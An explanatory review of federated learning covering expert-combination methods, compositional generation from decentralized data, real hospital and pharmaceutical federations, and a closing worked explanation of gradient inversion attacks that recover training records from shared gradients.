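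Freezing most of the network also limits what an expert can learn. Freezing works for new knowledge, but Morrison and colleagues found that it fails when a model has to change its behaviour. Learning to use tools, for example, involves special new tokens. An expert that couldn't adjust the shared layers that read and write tokens scored 20.3 on tool use, barely above the 19.6 of a model without tool training, while an expert that could adjust them scored 46.4. Their method therefore lets each client change some shared layers and averages those layers at the end, while the feed-forward experts stay separate. Combining the experts lost almost no performance, but the router was trained on a sample of every client's data, amounting to 5% of the fine-tuning examples.

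Diffusion experts need less in common because only their outputs are combined. McAllister and colleagues point out that each could even have a different architecture. Jiang, Seraj and colleagues combined two experts that predicted the added noise with six that predicted the flow, using a formula to convert the noise predictions into flows. The mixed group had a slightly better FID than eight flow experts (11.88 against 12.45). All eight experts in the mixed group still worked on images compressed by the same public autoencoder.

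### The cost in memory

A combined model grows with every client. FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters with eight experts, of which 20 billion are active when four experts run, so each expert takes about 4 billion parameters and the shared layers take about 3 billion. Forty hospitals would need a model of more than 170 billion parameters, and a million phones could not use this design. The diffusion experts also take more memory as their number grows. Running only the top expert takes little more compute than running a single model, but all eight must stay in memory because any of them may run at the next step.

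Distillation can then shrink the system to a single model. McAllister and colleagues trained one ordinary diffusion model to imitate the eight experts, and its FID was 7.76, about the same as the 7.82 of a model trained directly on the data. Distillation used the original images to decide which expert to imitate, so clients with private data would have to use generated images instead.

The other option is to make the experts smaller. *FlexMoRE* (2026) keeps the public expert at full size and stores the private ones as *low-rank* matrices, which are products of two much thinner matrices and can differ in size from client to client. DistMoE's results suggest that experts can be made too small. With the 2.7-billion-parameter model, full-size experts reached 71.3% on a general test of questions about images, while low-rank experts scored 42.9%, the same as the public model. The low-rank version,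 which ran 64 small experts at once, also needed more memory, at 62 gigabytes against 26 for the full-size experts.

### Evidence that no single expert has

A router cannot make up for what the experts failed to learn in separate training. In the earlier example of a disease with five cases at each of forty hospitals, no expert learns much about the disease, so the router has no suitable expert for such a scan. Repeated averaging, despite its problems, can combine small contributions from many clients. Experts are much better suited to covering the union of large, distinct modes than to learning rare cases scattered across clients.

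Zhang, Ding and Low (2025), in *PC-MoE*, describe an intermediate arrangement in which eight parties each keep their own copy of the shared layers and host an eighth of the experts. During training, a party's router can send the internal signals for some tokens, but never the text, to an expert on another party's computer. That computer later receives the gradient it needs to update the expert, so an expert can learn from everyone's data. Average accuracy on seven language tests was 38.6% when the parties trained alone, 40.3% with PC-MoE and 40.9% with all the data in one place, and each party needed about a third of the usual peak memory. But the parties have to stay connected and take turns throughout training and whenever they use the model.

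## Can the combined model produce combinations that no client has seen?

A model can cover every client's data without combining features from different clients. With perfect experts and a perfect router, the density of the combined output at $x$ is the weighted average of the clients' densities at $x$. If no client could have produced $x$, that average is zero, so the system can produce only what some client could have produced. A model that fits the pooled data perfectly has the same limit.

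Sometimes even the clients' combined data doesn't cover every situation the model must handle. *Compositional Generative Modeling from Decentralized Data* (Morshed and Boddeti, 2026) gives the example of three robots, one that has driven only in rain, another only in wind and a third only over varied ground. None of them has data on rough ground in wind and rain, but any of them may have to drive in those conditions. Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations of familiar factors *compositional generalization*.

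### Four quadrants, one of them empty

Morshed and Boddeti reduce the problem to points in a plane. Each point has two attributes, left or right and top or bottom. Between them, two clients hold points in every quadrant except the top right. Morshed and Boddeti trained a federated flow model, a set of experts with a router, and a set of experts weighted by estimated densities. None of these filled the empty quadrant, even when both clients had random samples from all three occupied quadrants.

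The usual way to ask for an unseen combination relies on *conditional independence*: given the input $x$, one attribute carries no further information about the other, so $p(y_1,y_2\mid x)=p(y_1\mid x)\,p(y_2\mid x)$. Bayes' rule then gives $p(x\mid y_1,y_2)\propto p(x\mid y_1)\,p(x\mid y_2)/p(x)$. In terms of scores (slopes of the log density), this becomes

$$s(x\mid y_1,y_2)=s(x\mid y_1)+s(x\mid y_2)-s(x).$$

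The sampler generates a point at the top right by adding the score for "right" to the score for "top" and subtracting the score for all the data. Morshed and Boddeti prove that the same rule holds for flows.

Suppose the clusters have their centres at $(\pm3,\pm3)$, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the three seen clusters are equally common. All the points on the right are at the bottom, so the score for "right" is $(3,-3)-x$. All the points at the top are on the left, so the score for "top" is $(-3,3)-x$. The rule then gives a distribution that peaks at about $(0.27,0.27)$, near the middle of the plane, where there are no data, instead of at $(3,3)$. It fails because the score for "right" also pushes points toward the bottom, and the score for "top" also pushes them toward the left.

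Subtracting something else fixes this. If the sampler subtracts the score of the bottom-left cluster alone, it gets

$$\big[(3,-3)-x\big]+\big[(-3,3)-x\big]-\big[(-3,-3)-x\big]=(3,3)-x,$$

which is exactly the score of the missing cluster. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, prove a general version. If the log density is a sum of one term per attribute, plus a constant for each combination, then the missing group equals bottom right plus top left minus bottom left.

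Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, found the same contrast in images. To draw several objects at once, they added the scores of models that each drew one object at a fixed place. This worked for several objects when they subtracted the score of an empty scene, but often gave a picture with no objects when they subtracted the score of all one-object images.

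Noise causes a further error, which *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) explains. Multiplying densities and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first, so a sampler that applies the rule at every noise level generally misses the distribution it aims for. (The identical round clusters in this example are an exception.)

### Making the attributes independent

Instead of changing the rule, one can change the model. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, add a penalty during training. For each combination that does occur, the penalty is the squared difference between the model's direct score for the combination and the score that the rule composes from its parts. Write $s_R$, $s_L$, $s_T$ and $s_B$ for the scores for right, left, top and bottom, and $s_0$ for the score without any attribute. If the penalty is zero everywhere for the three seen quadrants,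 then their direct scores combine to

$$(s_R+s_B-s_0)+(s_L+s_T-s_0)-(s_L+s_B-s_0)=s_R+s_T-s_0.$$

The left side equals bottom right plus top left minus bottom left, so the ordinary rule now gives the missing quadrant. The model produces this quadrant by learning a meaning of "right" that differs from the one in its training data.

Applying the independence penalty separately at each client isn't enough. Suppose client 1 has only the two left clusters and client 2 has only the two bottom ones. Each client has one attribute that never varies, so the two attributes are already independent there and the penalty changes nothing. In the mixture of the two clients, however, the attributes are dependent. If the clients have equal weight and each client's two clusters are equally common, a very noisy point near the centre came from the right with probability 1/4 and from the top with probability 1/4.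 If the attributes were independent, it would have come from the top-right cluster with probability 1/16, but the actual probability is 0 because neither client has that cluster.

Composing the two clients' experts gets only one of the two attributes right. If the sampler combines "top" from client 1 with "right" from client 2 and subtracts client 2's general score, the output centres on $(0,3)$, which is at the top but midway between left and right. If it subtracts client 1's general score instead, the output centres on $(3,0)$, which is at the right but midway between top and bottom. The two experts have different general scores, and neither is the right one to subtract.

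### How many combinations are enough?

Morshed and Boddeti give a minimum for the share of all possible combinations that the clients must hold between them. If attribute $i$ has $|\mathcal{Y}_i|$ possible values and there are $|\mathcal{Y}|$ combinations in total, the minimum is

$$C_{\min}=\frac{1+\sum_i\left(|\mathcal{Y}_i|-1\right)}{|\mathcal{Y}|}.$$

The numerator counts one reference combination, plus one for each further value of each attribute. For the quadrants it is $1+1+1=3$, so three of the four combinations can be enough. For ten digits in ten colours it is $1+9+9=19$, so 19 of the 100 could be enough.

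It also matters which combinations the clients hold. Suppose digits 0 to 4 occur in each of the first five colours and digits 5 to 9 in each of the other five. These 50 combinations are far more than 19 and include every digit and colour, but no chain of additions and subtractions leads from them to a 0 in the tenth colour. Mahajan and colleagues prove that their guarantee cannot extend to combinations that can't be reached this way.

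The earlier example of the thin pen and the thick marker has this defect. One client has thin 0s and 1s and the other has thick 8s and 9s, so together they cover four of the eight combinations, and the minimum is five. Nothing in the data shows whether thick strokes come from the marker or are part of what makes an 8. A third client with thin 8s would add the fifth combination and resolve the ambiguity.

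The number of combinations needed grows slowly as attributes are added. Three attributes with 100 values each have a million combinations, but by Mahajan and colleagues' theorem, which applies to attributes with many values, about 15,000 random draws are enough with a probability of at least 90%.

### Decentralized Compositional Flow Matching

Morshed and Boddeti's method, *Decentralized Compositional Flow Matching* (DCFM), is designed to make the independence hold across clients. Each client first trains a flow model on its own data with the local penalty. For some examples, the client hides all labels but one, so that the model also learns what "4" means regardless of colour. The clients then share their models, and the method continues in one of two ways.

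In DCFM-A, each client keeps training its own expert while the others stay frozen. For every example, the client randomly picks which expert supplies each term of the sampling rule, then adjusts its own expert so that the composed flow matches its direct flow for that combination. This pushes the experts towards a common general term. Because each client adapts to old versions of the other experts, the clients may have to repeat the exchange, usually for one to three rounds.

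In DCFM-B, a server or one of the clients distils the experts into a single student. The frozen experts generate samples, and the student learns to reproduce the experts' flows on those samples, with the independence penalty applied to its own output. Because all the terms come from one model, only one general term needs subtracting. Each client sends one model and receives one, whereas a hundred rounds of federated averaging would take 200 transfers per client.

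Morshed and Boddeti tested both on coloured MNIST digits, with 50 of the 100 combinations spread over ten clients at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. In a second test, they used recordings of a robot arm moving a cube between the four quadrants of its workspace. Neither of the two clients had diagonal moves, so their data covered 12 of the 16 combinations of start and destination. The table gives the results for clients with different data. The digit columns show the FID (lower is better), and the robot columns show the percentage of successful moves. All methods include a penalty for dependence between attributes, which the first three apply only locally.

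| Method | Digits, seen | Digits, unseen | Robot, seen | Robot, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 15.81 | 17.12 | 27.7 | 9.0 |
| Experts with a router | 7.99 | 18.84 | 67.7 | 29.7 |
| Experts weighted by estimated density | 8.17 | 31.36 | 68.7 | 18.3 |
| DCFM-A (experts) | 7.33 | 9.29 | 68.3 | 53.0 |
| DCFM-B (one student) | 8.49 | 9.15 | 65.7 | 54.7 |

On unseen combinations, DCFM had about half the FID of the best other method and a much higher success rate, with little or no loss on the seen ones. Without the local penalty, the other three methods scored between 17.98 and 38.27 on unseen digits. Adding the penalty helped all three when the clients had similar data. When the data differed, it helped two of them but made the router's experts slightly worse, as the quadrant example would suggest.

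The student's images of unseen combinations had lower recall than the experts' images, so they were less varied. Morshed and Boddeti suspect this is because the student learns from samples the experts generate, which contain small errors. DCFM also needs four or five times as many forward passes per training step as ordinary flow matching. The extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, since the other methods need about as much once they include the local penalty.

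Both tests gave the models far more than the minimum, with 50 combinations of digit and colour when 19 could suffice, and 12 robot moves when 7 could. Tests close to the minimum would show much better whether the theory describes what neural networks do.

### Chest X-rays and the independence assumption

The third experiment used over 100,000 chest X-rays with labels for 14 diseases, split among four clients. Most of the $2^{14}$ possible combinations never occur, so Morshed and Boddeti kept the 54 that each make up at least 0.1% of the data. They trained a classifier only on generated X-rays and measured how often it found the exact set of diseases in real ones. DCFM's images had about the same FID as those from other methods, but the classifier trained on them was better at recognising diseases that occur together.

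This result covers rare combinations, not unseen ones. Each of the 54 combinations has at least roughly a hundred real images, and the researchers had too few real examples of the rare ones to score seen and unseen combinations separately. With digits, a computer can make a correct yellow 0 for comparison by colouring a real 0. But if no patient in the data has had two diseases together, there is no real image to compare with the generated one, and a convincing image could be wrong.

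Diseases interact, which makes errors likely when a model combines them in ways no client has seen. Gaudi and colleagues restrict their theory to attributes that don't cause one another or hide one another in the image. But pneumonia can cause fluid to collect around the lung, and the fluid can hide a tumour. A model that treats the three as independent may generate an X-ray that no real patient would have.

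DCFM also requires every client to know the full list of attributes and to label its data with them. Hospitals record diagnoses and scanner models, but the sampling rule can't use a factor that nobody has named.

### Unseen combinations in pooled data

Much of the difficulty does not come from federation. Gaudi and colleagues trained diffusion models centrally on coloured digits, with some digit-colour combinations missing. When they used the rule to generate the missing combinations, classifiers found the right digit and colour in 7.4% of images from a standard model and 52.4% of images from a model with the independence penalty. Even when the training data contained every combination in equal numbers, digit and colour were slightly dependent in the standard model.

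They also tried the four-quadrant problem on photographs of celebrities, training on every combination of gender and smile except smiling men. Generating smiling men directly succeeded in 2.5% of images with the standard model and 8.6% with the penalised one. Composing with the sampling rule gave 10.6% and 8.8%. Separate models for each attribute reached 24.2%, but their images were far less realistic (an FID of 80.4, against 43.8 with the penalty). These models had all the data in one place and still usually failed on two yes-or-no attributes, so we can infer little about real images at hospitals from the results on coloured digits.

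Two factors combine well when they change different parts of the data. Bradley and colleagues found that whether they do can depend on details as small as colour channels. Their models could combine yellow objects with blue, cyan or magenta ones in the same picture, but not with brown, grey, green or red ones. Yellow differs from their grey background mainly in the blue channel, and the colours that worked have nearly the same blue value as the background.

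Recognising an unseen combination seems easier than generating one. Mahajan and colleagues trained a classifier whose score is a sum of one term per attribute, then corrected it for the groups missing from training. They removed one group at a time, such as waterbirds photographed on land, from standard datasets and measured accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst. That accuracy rose from 43.0% with ordinary training to 78.7% with their method on the bird photographs, and from 39.0% to 81.8% on celebrity faces.

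Results were less encouraging in a test on real hospital images. Kaai, Hossain and Rambhatla (*Bringing Equity to Classification*, 2023) pooled tissue images from four hospitals but kept the tumour images from only one of them. The model found 96.2% of tumours in held-out images from the training hospitals and 49.6% at a fifth hospital. A model trained with tumour images from all four hospitals found 80.6% at the fifth.

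The four hospitals supplied five of the eight combinations of hospital and diagnosis, exactly the minimum the theory requires. But the theory covers only those four hospitals, and images from the fifth looked different. Kaai and colleagues' method raised the figure to 67.0%. It pulls together the features of same-class images from different hospitals and pushes apart those of different classes from the same hospital, so the network learns from healthy tissue which differences come only from the hospital.

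### Styles without labels

*PaDPaF* treats whatever is peculiar to a client as that client's style, so it doesn't need style labels. The clients average the part of a GAN that handles content, and each keeps a small private part that adds its own style. During training, a client generates pairs of images with the same content code and different style codes, and trains the shared discriminator to give both the same content features. The client can then generate, in its own style, a digit that is missing from its own data.

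The shared features capture content. They were trained without labels, and a linear classifier on them recognised 98.1% of MNIST digits. The average FID across the eight clients was 8.28, against 60.46 for Ditto, which gives each client its own model and keeps it close to the shared one. Ditto with FedProx's penalty averaged 81.3 (the paper prints 53.55, but that is the last client's score). These figures don't separate digits a client had from digits it lacked, so the evidence that the model can produce unseen combinations comes mostly from the sample images.

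The samples also show that the network learned mirroring as part of the digit 7. Only the client with mirrored images had any 7s, and the 7s generated for the other clients came out mirrored too. According to the paper, the generator's design gives it no way to learn mirroring as a style, and a better architecture might help. If other clients also had the mirroring client's other digits, the data were enough in principle to separate mirroring from digit identity.

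### Facts held by different language-model experts

For language models, the equivalent of a missing quadrant is a question that requires one fact from each of two clients. FlexOlmo's tests didn't include such questions. Chen, Hoang and colleagues tested them in *Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness* (2025), using *low-rank adapters*, which are small sets of weights added to a pretrained model. They trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where people live, using real names but false facts. They then combined the adapters and asked where a person's spouse lives.

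Accuracy was between 1% and 8.8% across six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. For a simplified one-layer model, Chen, Hoang and colleagues prove that adding two such adapters blends the two stored answers instead of chaining them. Combining adapters also hurt arithmetic. A 7-billion-parameter maths model's score on a set of hard word problems fell from 68% to 34% after they averaged in two adapters trained on easier versions.

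FlexOlmo's experts are whole feed-forward layers rather than adapters, so its combined model may do better. Larger adapters probably wouldn't help. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found that increasing adapter rank barely changed accuracy on two-step questions, and that accuracy depended on what the pretraining data covered.

Accuracy on the real names did rise, to between 73.5% and 95.1%, when Chen, Hoang and colleagues added worked examples to both adapters' training data. The examples used invented facts about invented people and wrote out the two-step reasoning. When only one adapter had the examples, accuracy stayed between 8.8% and 35.3%. Examples that paired each client's relation with a different one, such as where someone studies, still gave 43.1% to 92.2%. Clients could share examples like these without revealing any of their own data, but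 they would have to know in advance what kind of question the combined model will be asked.

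## What happens when hospitals and companies train together on their real data?

Most of the evidence so far comes from datasets that researchers split among simulated clients. Real collaborations are rare. *FedAgain* (Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only about 5.2% of medical federated studies used real data from several sites.

Studies on real institutional data usually have no pooled model to compare against, because institutions train together when they can't pool their data. The exceptions use scans that researchers had already collected in one place, such as those used for the five-site brain-scan generator and Chhetri and colleagues' brain-tumour scans, on which FedAvg came close to pooled training.

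Researchers compare the shared model with the model that each site trains alone, and the result depends on whose patients they test on. On a site's own patients, the shared model can perform better just because it trained on more cases. At a hospital that took no part in training, its performance also depends on how well it generalizes to unfamiliar patients, scanners and treatment practices.

### Hospitals left out of training

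*Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) reports one of the first large studies of this kind. Twenty institutes on four continents trained a model called EXAM on 16,148 patients with symptoms of COVID-19. From a chest X-ray and 19 entries in the medical record, such as age, blood tests and vital signs, EXAM predicts the most intensive oxygen treatment a patient will need within 24 or 72 hours. Its score runs from 0 (no extra oxygen) through 0.75 (a ventilator) to 1 (death).

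The smallest site had 24 cases and the largest 2,994, and three sites together had more than half of all cases. At six sites every patient had tested positive for the virus, while at the second-largest site only 4.9% had. Dayan and colleagues made no thorough attempt to harmonise the records.

For the 24-hour prediction, the sites' own models averaged an AUC of 0.795 on their own test patients, but 0.667 on the test patients of all twenty sites. The shared model reached 0.920. The 0.128 drop between the two local figures is evidence that the sites differ in ways that matter for prediction, and the shared model performed well despite those differences.

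Dayan and colleagues then tested EXAM at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not taken part in training. The average AUC was 0.944 at 24 hours and 0.924 at 72 hours, better than at the training sites. At the largest of the three, EXAM identified 95.0% of the patients who would be on a ventilator or dead within 24 hours and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the others. This is a good result, but EXAM probably did not have to handle much new variation, because five of the training sites were in the Boston area and probably treat similar patients in similar ways.

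In *Federated deep learning for detecting COVID-19 lung abnormalities in CT*, three Hong Kong hospitals trained a model to find signs of COVID-19 in lung scans. The researchers tested it on scans from mainland China and Germany and report that it generalised well, but the whole study had only 132 patients.

A model may not work well at a new hospital. Kaai and colleagues' tumour detector did far worse at a hospital outside its training set. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* attributes such failures to differences in imaging devices and patient populations.

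The largest test on sites left out of training concerns glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour that affects about three people in 100,000. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to outline the tumour on MRI scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. Six sites were kept out of training. The study is known as FeTS (Federated Tumor Segmentation).

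Training began from a public model that had been trained on 231 cases from 16 sites. Pati and colleagues used the Dice score, where 1 is a perfect match, to measure how well each model's outlines overlapped with the experts'. On the core of the tumour, the part that matters for surgery, the public model averaged 0.62 on patients whom the sites had held back. The shared model scored about 0.82 on the same patients, a 33% improvement, and improved on the public model by 27% at the left-out sites. On the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye, the improvement was 27% on the held-back patients and 15% at the left-out sites.

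Most of the gain therefore carried over to hospitals that had contributed no data. But the gain is measured against a model trained on 27 times fewer cases, so it doesn't show how much better the shared model is than one a hospital could have trained itself.

The study also ran into a problem that is rare in simulated splits. One site had drawn many of its tumour outlines wrongly. The shared model kept scoring badly on that site's validation scans, but its average score across all sites didn't suffer. Low scores at one site could also mean that its patients are unusual, in which case the federation would be failing on the variation it was set up to capture. Someone at the site has to look at the scans, because the scores alone aren't enough to tell the two cases apart.

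### Small sites, large sites and rare outcomes

The supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* gives the gain in AUC from EXAM, the shared model, at six of the twenty sites. The table lists the 95% interval for EXAM's AUC minus the local model's. The last column covers only patients who needed a ventilator or died, a rarer outcome because they are a subset of the patients who needed any oxygen.

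| Cases at the site | Gain, any oxygen treatment | Gain, ventilator or death |
|---|---|---|
| 2,994 | 0.010 to 0.013 | 0.012 to 0.046 |
| 1,786 | 0.028 to 0.036 | 0.061 to 0.126 |
| 1,065 | 0.033 to 0.040 | 0.047 to 0.093 |
| 853 | 0.078 to 0.094 | 0.095 to 0.188 |
| 637 | 0.052 to 0.062 | 0.058 to 0.110 |
| 346 | 0.040 to 0.057 | 0.024 to 0.163 |

The largest site gained least, but the gain doesn't grow steadily as sites get smaller. The site with 853 cases gained most. At all six sites, the interval's midpoint is higher for the rarer outcome, which is EXAM's best evidence that training together helps with rare cases. The intervals are probably too narrow, though. For the smallest site in the table, the supplement's significance test on any oxygen treatment gives a p-value of 0.08, which doesn't fit an interval that lies well above zero.

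Dayan and colleagues also single out a site with 99 patients, most of them only mildly ill. The shared model did better than the local one on the site's two severe cases and raised far fewer false alarms. With so few severe cases, this illustrates the benefit but doesn't prove it.

A small hospital could instead use a model from a larger one. Dayan and colleagues tested this with models from five Boston-area sites that had more data. At the small sites, the shared model performed much better than either those models or the sites' own.

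The clearest evidence on which hospitals gain from federated training comes from Brazil. In *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) used records of 17,022 patients from 21 hospitals to predict death from 22 routine measurements. They trained three kinds of model both locally and federated, then compared the two versions at each hospital on patients held back from training.

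They combined two of the three models by federated averaging. A small neural network gained 0.060 in AUC on average. Logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per measurement, gained 0.002. A model this simple needs few patients to train, and most hospitals could train one alone that performed about as well on their own patients.

The third was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. The hospitals grew 550 trees in all, each contributing in proportion to its number of patients, and every hospital then used the whole forest. The server doesn't average the trees, so the forest combines separately trained models. The forest gained 0.053 on average, and 16 of the 21 hospitals did better with it than alone.

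The gains went mostly to hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. The smallest, with 86 patients, gained 0.37 with the forest (95% interval 0.09 to 0.63), but its test set could have held only about 17 patients. Its share of the 550 trees was about three, so if its local model had only those three trees, part of the gain comes from having more trees. Across all three methods, the interval included zero at most hospitals.

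Some hospitals did better with models trained only on their own data. At the two largest, the local logistic regression and neural network were slightly but significantly better than the shared versions. One state hospital scored 0.088 lower with the shared neural network than with its local one (interval 0.027 to 0.153), and Wichmann and colleagues think its patients differed too much from those at the other hospitals.

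They recommend that each hospital validate the shared model locally before relying on it. A large hospital can do that and keep whichever model performs better. A small hospital can tell which is better only if the difference is very large, as it was at the hospital with 86 patients.

More hospitals may come to face the same problem as small ones. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, which covers anal cancer, argues that genetic profiling is dividing common cancers into collections of rarer ones. A hospital with many lung-cancer patients may then have very few of any one subtype.

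### Sharing only part of the network

When the shared model suits some sites badly, each site can keep part of it private. Ten drug companies did this in a project that *MELLODDY* (2022) describes. They trained on 2.6 billion measurements of 21 million molecules in more than 40,000 assays. An assay is a laboratory test of, for example, whether a molecule blocks a protein or harms the heart. Only about 0.3% of the possible molecule-assay pairs have a measurement.

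*Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* describes a network with two parts. The companies jointly train a *trunk*, which turns a molecule's structure into features. Each company also has its own *head*, which predicts that company's assay results from those features and never leaves the company. The companies don't have to tell one another what their assays measure.

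This arrangement avoids two of the main causes of loss in federated averaging. The server combines the companies' updates to the trunk at every training step, so there is no client drift. Since each company has its own outputs, one company's training can't lower the scores of a class that only another company has.

Every company's models improved, but not by much. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review, reports an average gain of 4% of the remaining distance to a perfect score for yes-or-no predictions and 2% for numerical ones. At 4%, a model that scored 0.70 out of 1 would rise to about 0.712. Another review, *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development*, notes that even companies that contributed a lot of data benefited. In Brazil, by contrast, the two largest hospitals gained nothing. The companies' private heads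 may be one reason for the difference.

The project also measured coverage directly, using a score proposed in *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022). The score is the share of molecules that the model can label as either active or inactive at a fixed error rate. The chemistry blog post *Paper comment* (2023) gives a median gain of 5.5%, but *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives 12%.

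*Paper comment* notes, however, that most of the newly covered molecules are ones the model now confidently calls inactive. Ruling molecules out is useful to a chemist, but most molecules are inactive in most assays, so wider coverage of inactive ones is weak evidence that the companies learned to find more of the rare active ones. The error guarantee also assumes that new molecules resemble those used to calibrate the score, which is doubtful for molecules unlike anything the company has tested.

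Because the heads are private, an eleventh company could not use the trunk without training a head on its own measurements, so a simple left-out-site test like EXAM's isn't possible. The project also produced ten models that share a trunk, and none of them predicts everything the ten companies have measured.

*Where ADMET models break, and why federation is the right fix*, by Apheris, a Berlin company that runs federations for drug makers, describes a current network with the same design. Five companies in the network train models of how the body absorbs, breaks down and reacts to a drug. They keep separate output heads because their laboratories use different protocols to measure nominally the same property, so a single output would have to fit conflicting labels.

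### New variation or only more data?

In all these studies, the shared model trained on more data than any site's own model. A gain could therefore come from new kinds of patients or molecules, or just from more examples of the same kinds.

Recent work on protein structures has the same ambiguity. OpenFold3 is an openly available model that predicts the shape of a protein together with the molecules bound to it. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the main public archive holds more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or investigational drug. Five drug companies therefore trained OpenFold3 further on more than 20,000 of their private structures. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that each company contributed several thousand structures and that the server averaged their models every ten optimiser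 steps, about as often as the network connections allowed.

On 1,056 structures the companies had held back, the shared model's share of accurate predictions was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than that of the best public model tested. It also beat every model trained on a single company's structures. These results come from the company that runs the platform. Each single-company model had roughly a fifth of the data, and all the test structures came from the same five companies, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from more varied data or just more data. Other federations are starting. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes a pilot in which five companies are training on data about antibodies and other biological drugs.

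The glioblastoma study comes closest to an answer, because Pati and colleagues trained in stages. An intermediate model used 2,471 cases from 35 sites, and the final one used 6,314 cases from 71 sites. The intermediate model was far better than the public starting model. The final model was not significantly better than the intermediate one at the left-out sites, even though it used more than twice as many cases and sites.

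They also had the four largest sites each train a model alone, starting from the same public model, and combined the four models' outputs. The final model from 71 sites did not do significantly better than this combination either.

A few dozen hospitals may already contain most of the variation in how these tumours look, or the test may no longer have been able to detect improvement. Pati and colleagues note that the intermediate model's errors were already within the range of disagreement between experts, and the comparison used only 154 cases. With so few cases, an unusual kind of tumour found at two or three of the added hospitals would hardly affect the average.

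Apheris argues that, for drug molecules, complementary data matter more than the amount of data. Its evidence is that the ten-company project gained most on assays of how the body handles a drug and on safety tests, which many companies run in similar forms. But Apheris also reports that the gains were largest where the companies' assays and molecules were most alike, so the gains seem to reflect extra data on the same question at least as much as new variation.

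Better evidence comes from a study that Apheris cites, by Schliephacke, Kuhn and Friedrich (2025) at the drug company Merck KGaA. Without using federated training, they added public measurements of six properties to the company's own. For one property, the public molecules were of kinds missing from the company's data, and the number of overconfident predictions halved. Where the public molecules mostly resembled the company's own, adding them didn't help and sometimes made the model's confidence less reliable.

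To separate the effect of variety from the effect of volume in a federation, researchers would have to hold the amount of data fixed. In EXAM, the largest site has 2,994 cases, or 18.5% of the total. Researchers could train one model on that site alone and a federated model on a random 18.5% of the cases at every site, then test both at a left-out hospital. Both models would have trained on the same number of cases, so any advantage of the federated model would have to come from variety. Comparing that federated model with the one trained on all 16,148 cases would then measure the value of volume.

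A tie would be harder to interpret, because losses from averaging could cancel a real benefit from varied data. Training a third model on the same sample in one place would show whether this had happened, but only for data that researchers are allowed to pool. The design would also sample rare cases poorly. The site with 24 patients would contribute four or five patients, and the site with two severe cases might contribute neither, so researchers would have to repeat the draw many times.

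Consortia could also test how the choice of partners affects the shared model. Apheris describes ways to cluster molecules across companies, without moving any structures, to estimate whether a dataset widens the range of chemistry or repeats it. A consortium could use that estimate to choose a similar partner and a dissimilar one, add the same amount of data from each in separate training runs, and compare the two models on molecules from a company that took part in neither run.

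## What do shared weights, gradients and generators reveal about the raw data?

Hospitals and companies in these federations exchange models because they can't exchange records, which protects patients only if a model reveals much less than the records would. When two Swedish healthcare providers trained a model together to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital, Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the shared weights might let one participant reconstruct another's private information. The project ended without an extension. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) recount the case in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* because such decisions depend on knowing when reconstruction works. Reconstruction works perfectly on some networks but fails on others even under conditions that favour the attacker.

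### One record and one division

The simplest model is a single linear unit, which turns a record $x$ into the output $z=w\cdot x+b$, with weights $w$ and a bias $b$. Let $e$ be the derivative of the loss $\ell$ with respect to $z$, which gives the size and direction of the error. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=e\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b}=e,$$

so dividing the first gradient by the second gives $x$. Suppose a client's only record is $(3,1)$ and the error is −0.2. The client sends $(-0.6,-0.2)$ for the weights and −0.2 for the bias, and the server divides them and gets $(3,1)$.

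Sending weights instead of gradients doesn't prevent the server from recovering $x$, because the server knows the weights it sent out and can subtract them. Extra local steps don't protect a client with one record either. Each step of plain gradient descent changes the bias by some amount $c$ and the weights by $cx$, so the ratio of the total changes is still $x$.

A second record does help. Add $(1,5)$ with an error of 0.6, which contributes $(0.6,3.0)$ and 0.6. The totals are $(0,2.8)$ and 0.4, and dividing them gives $(0,7)$, which is neither record. The division now returns a mixture,

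$$\frac{\sum_i e_i x_i}{\sum_i e_i},$$

in which the first record has a weight of −0.5 and the second a weight of 1.5. Because the errors have opposite signs, the result lies outside the range of both records.

### Recovering a whole batch

The first layer of a network has many such units, often followed by ReLU, a function that outputs zero whenever $z$ is negative. A unit that outputs zero for a record gets no gradient from it, so each unit's gradient combines only the records that activate it. If only one record activates a unit, the division recovers that record exactly.

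In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) use the records already recovered to find the others. Suppose a second unit responds only to $(3,1)$. The server recovers this record, runs it through the model and finds that it contributed $(-0.6,-0.2)$ to the first unit's weight gradient and −0.2 to its bias gradient. Subtracting these contributions leaves $(0.6,3.0)$ and 0.6, and dividing the first by the second gives $(1,5)$. The server also needs each record's label, which it finds by trying every class and keeping the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient. If no class does, the candidate was a mixture of records and the server discards it.

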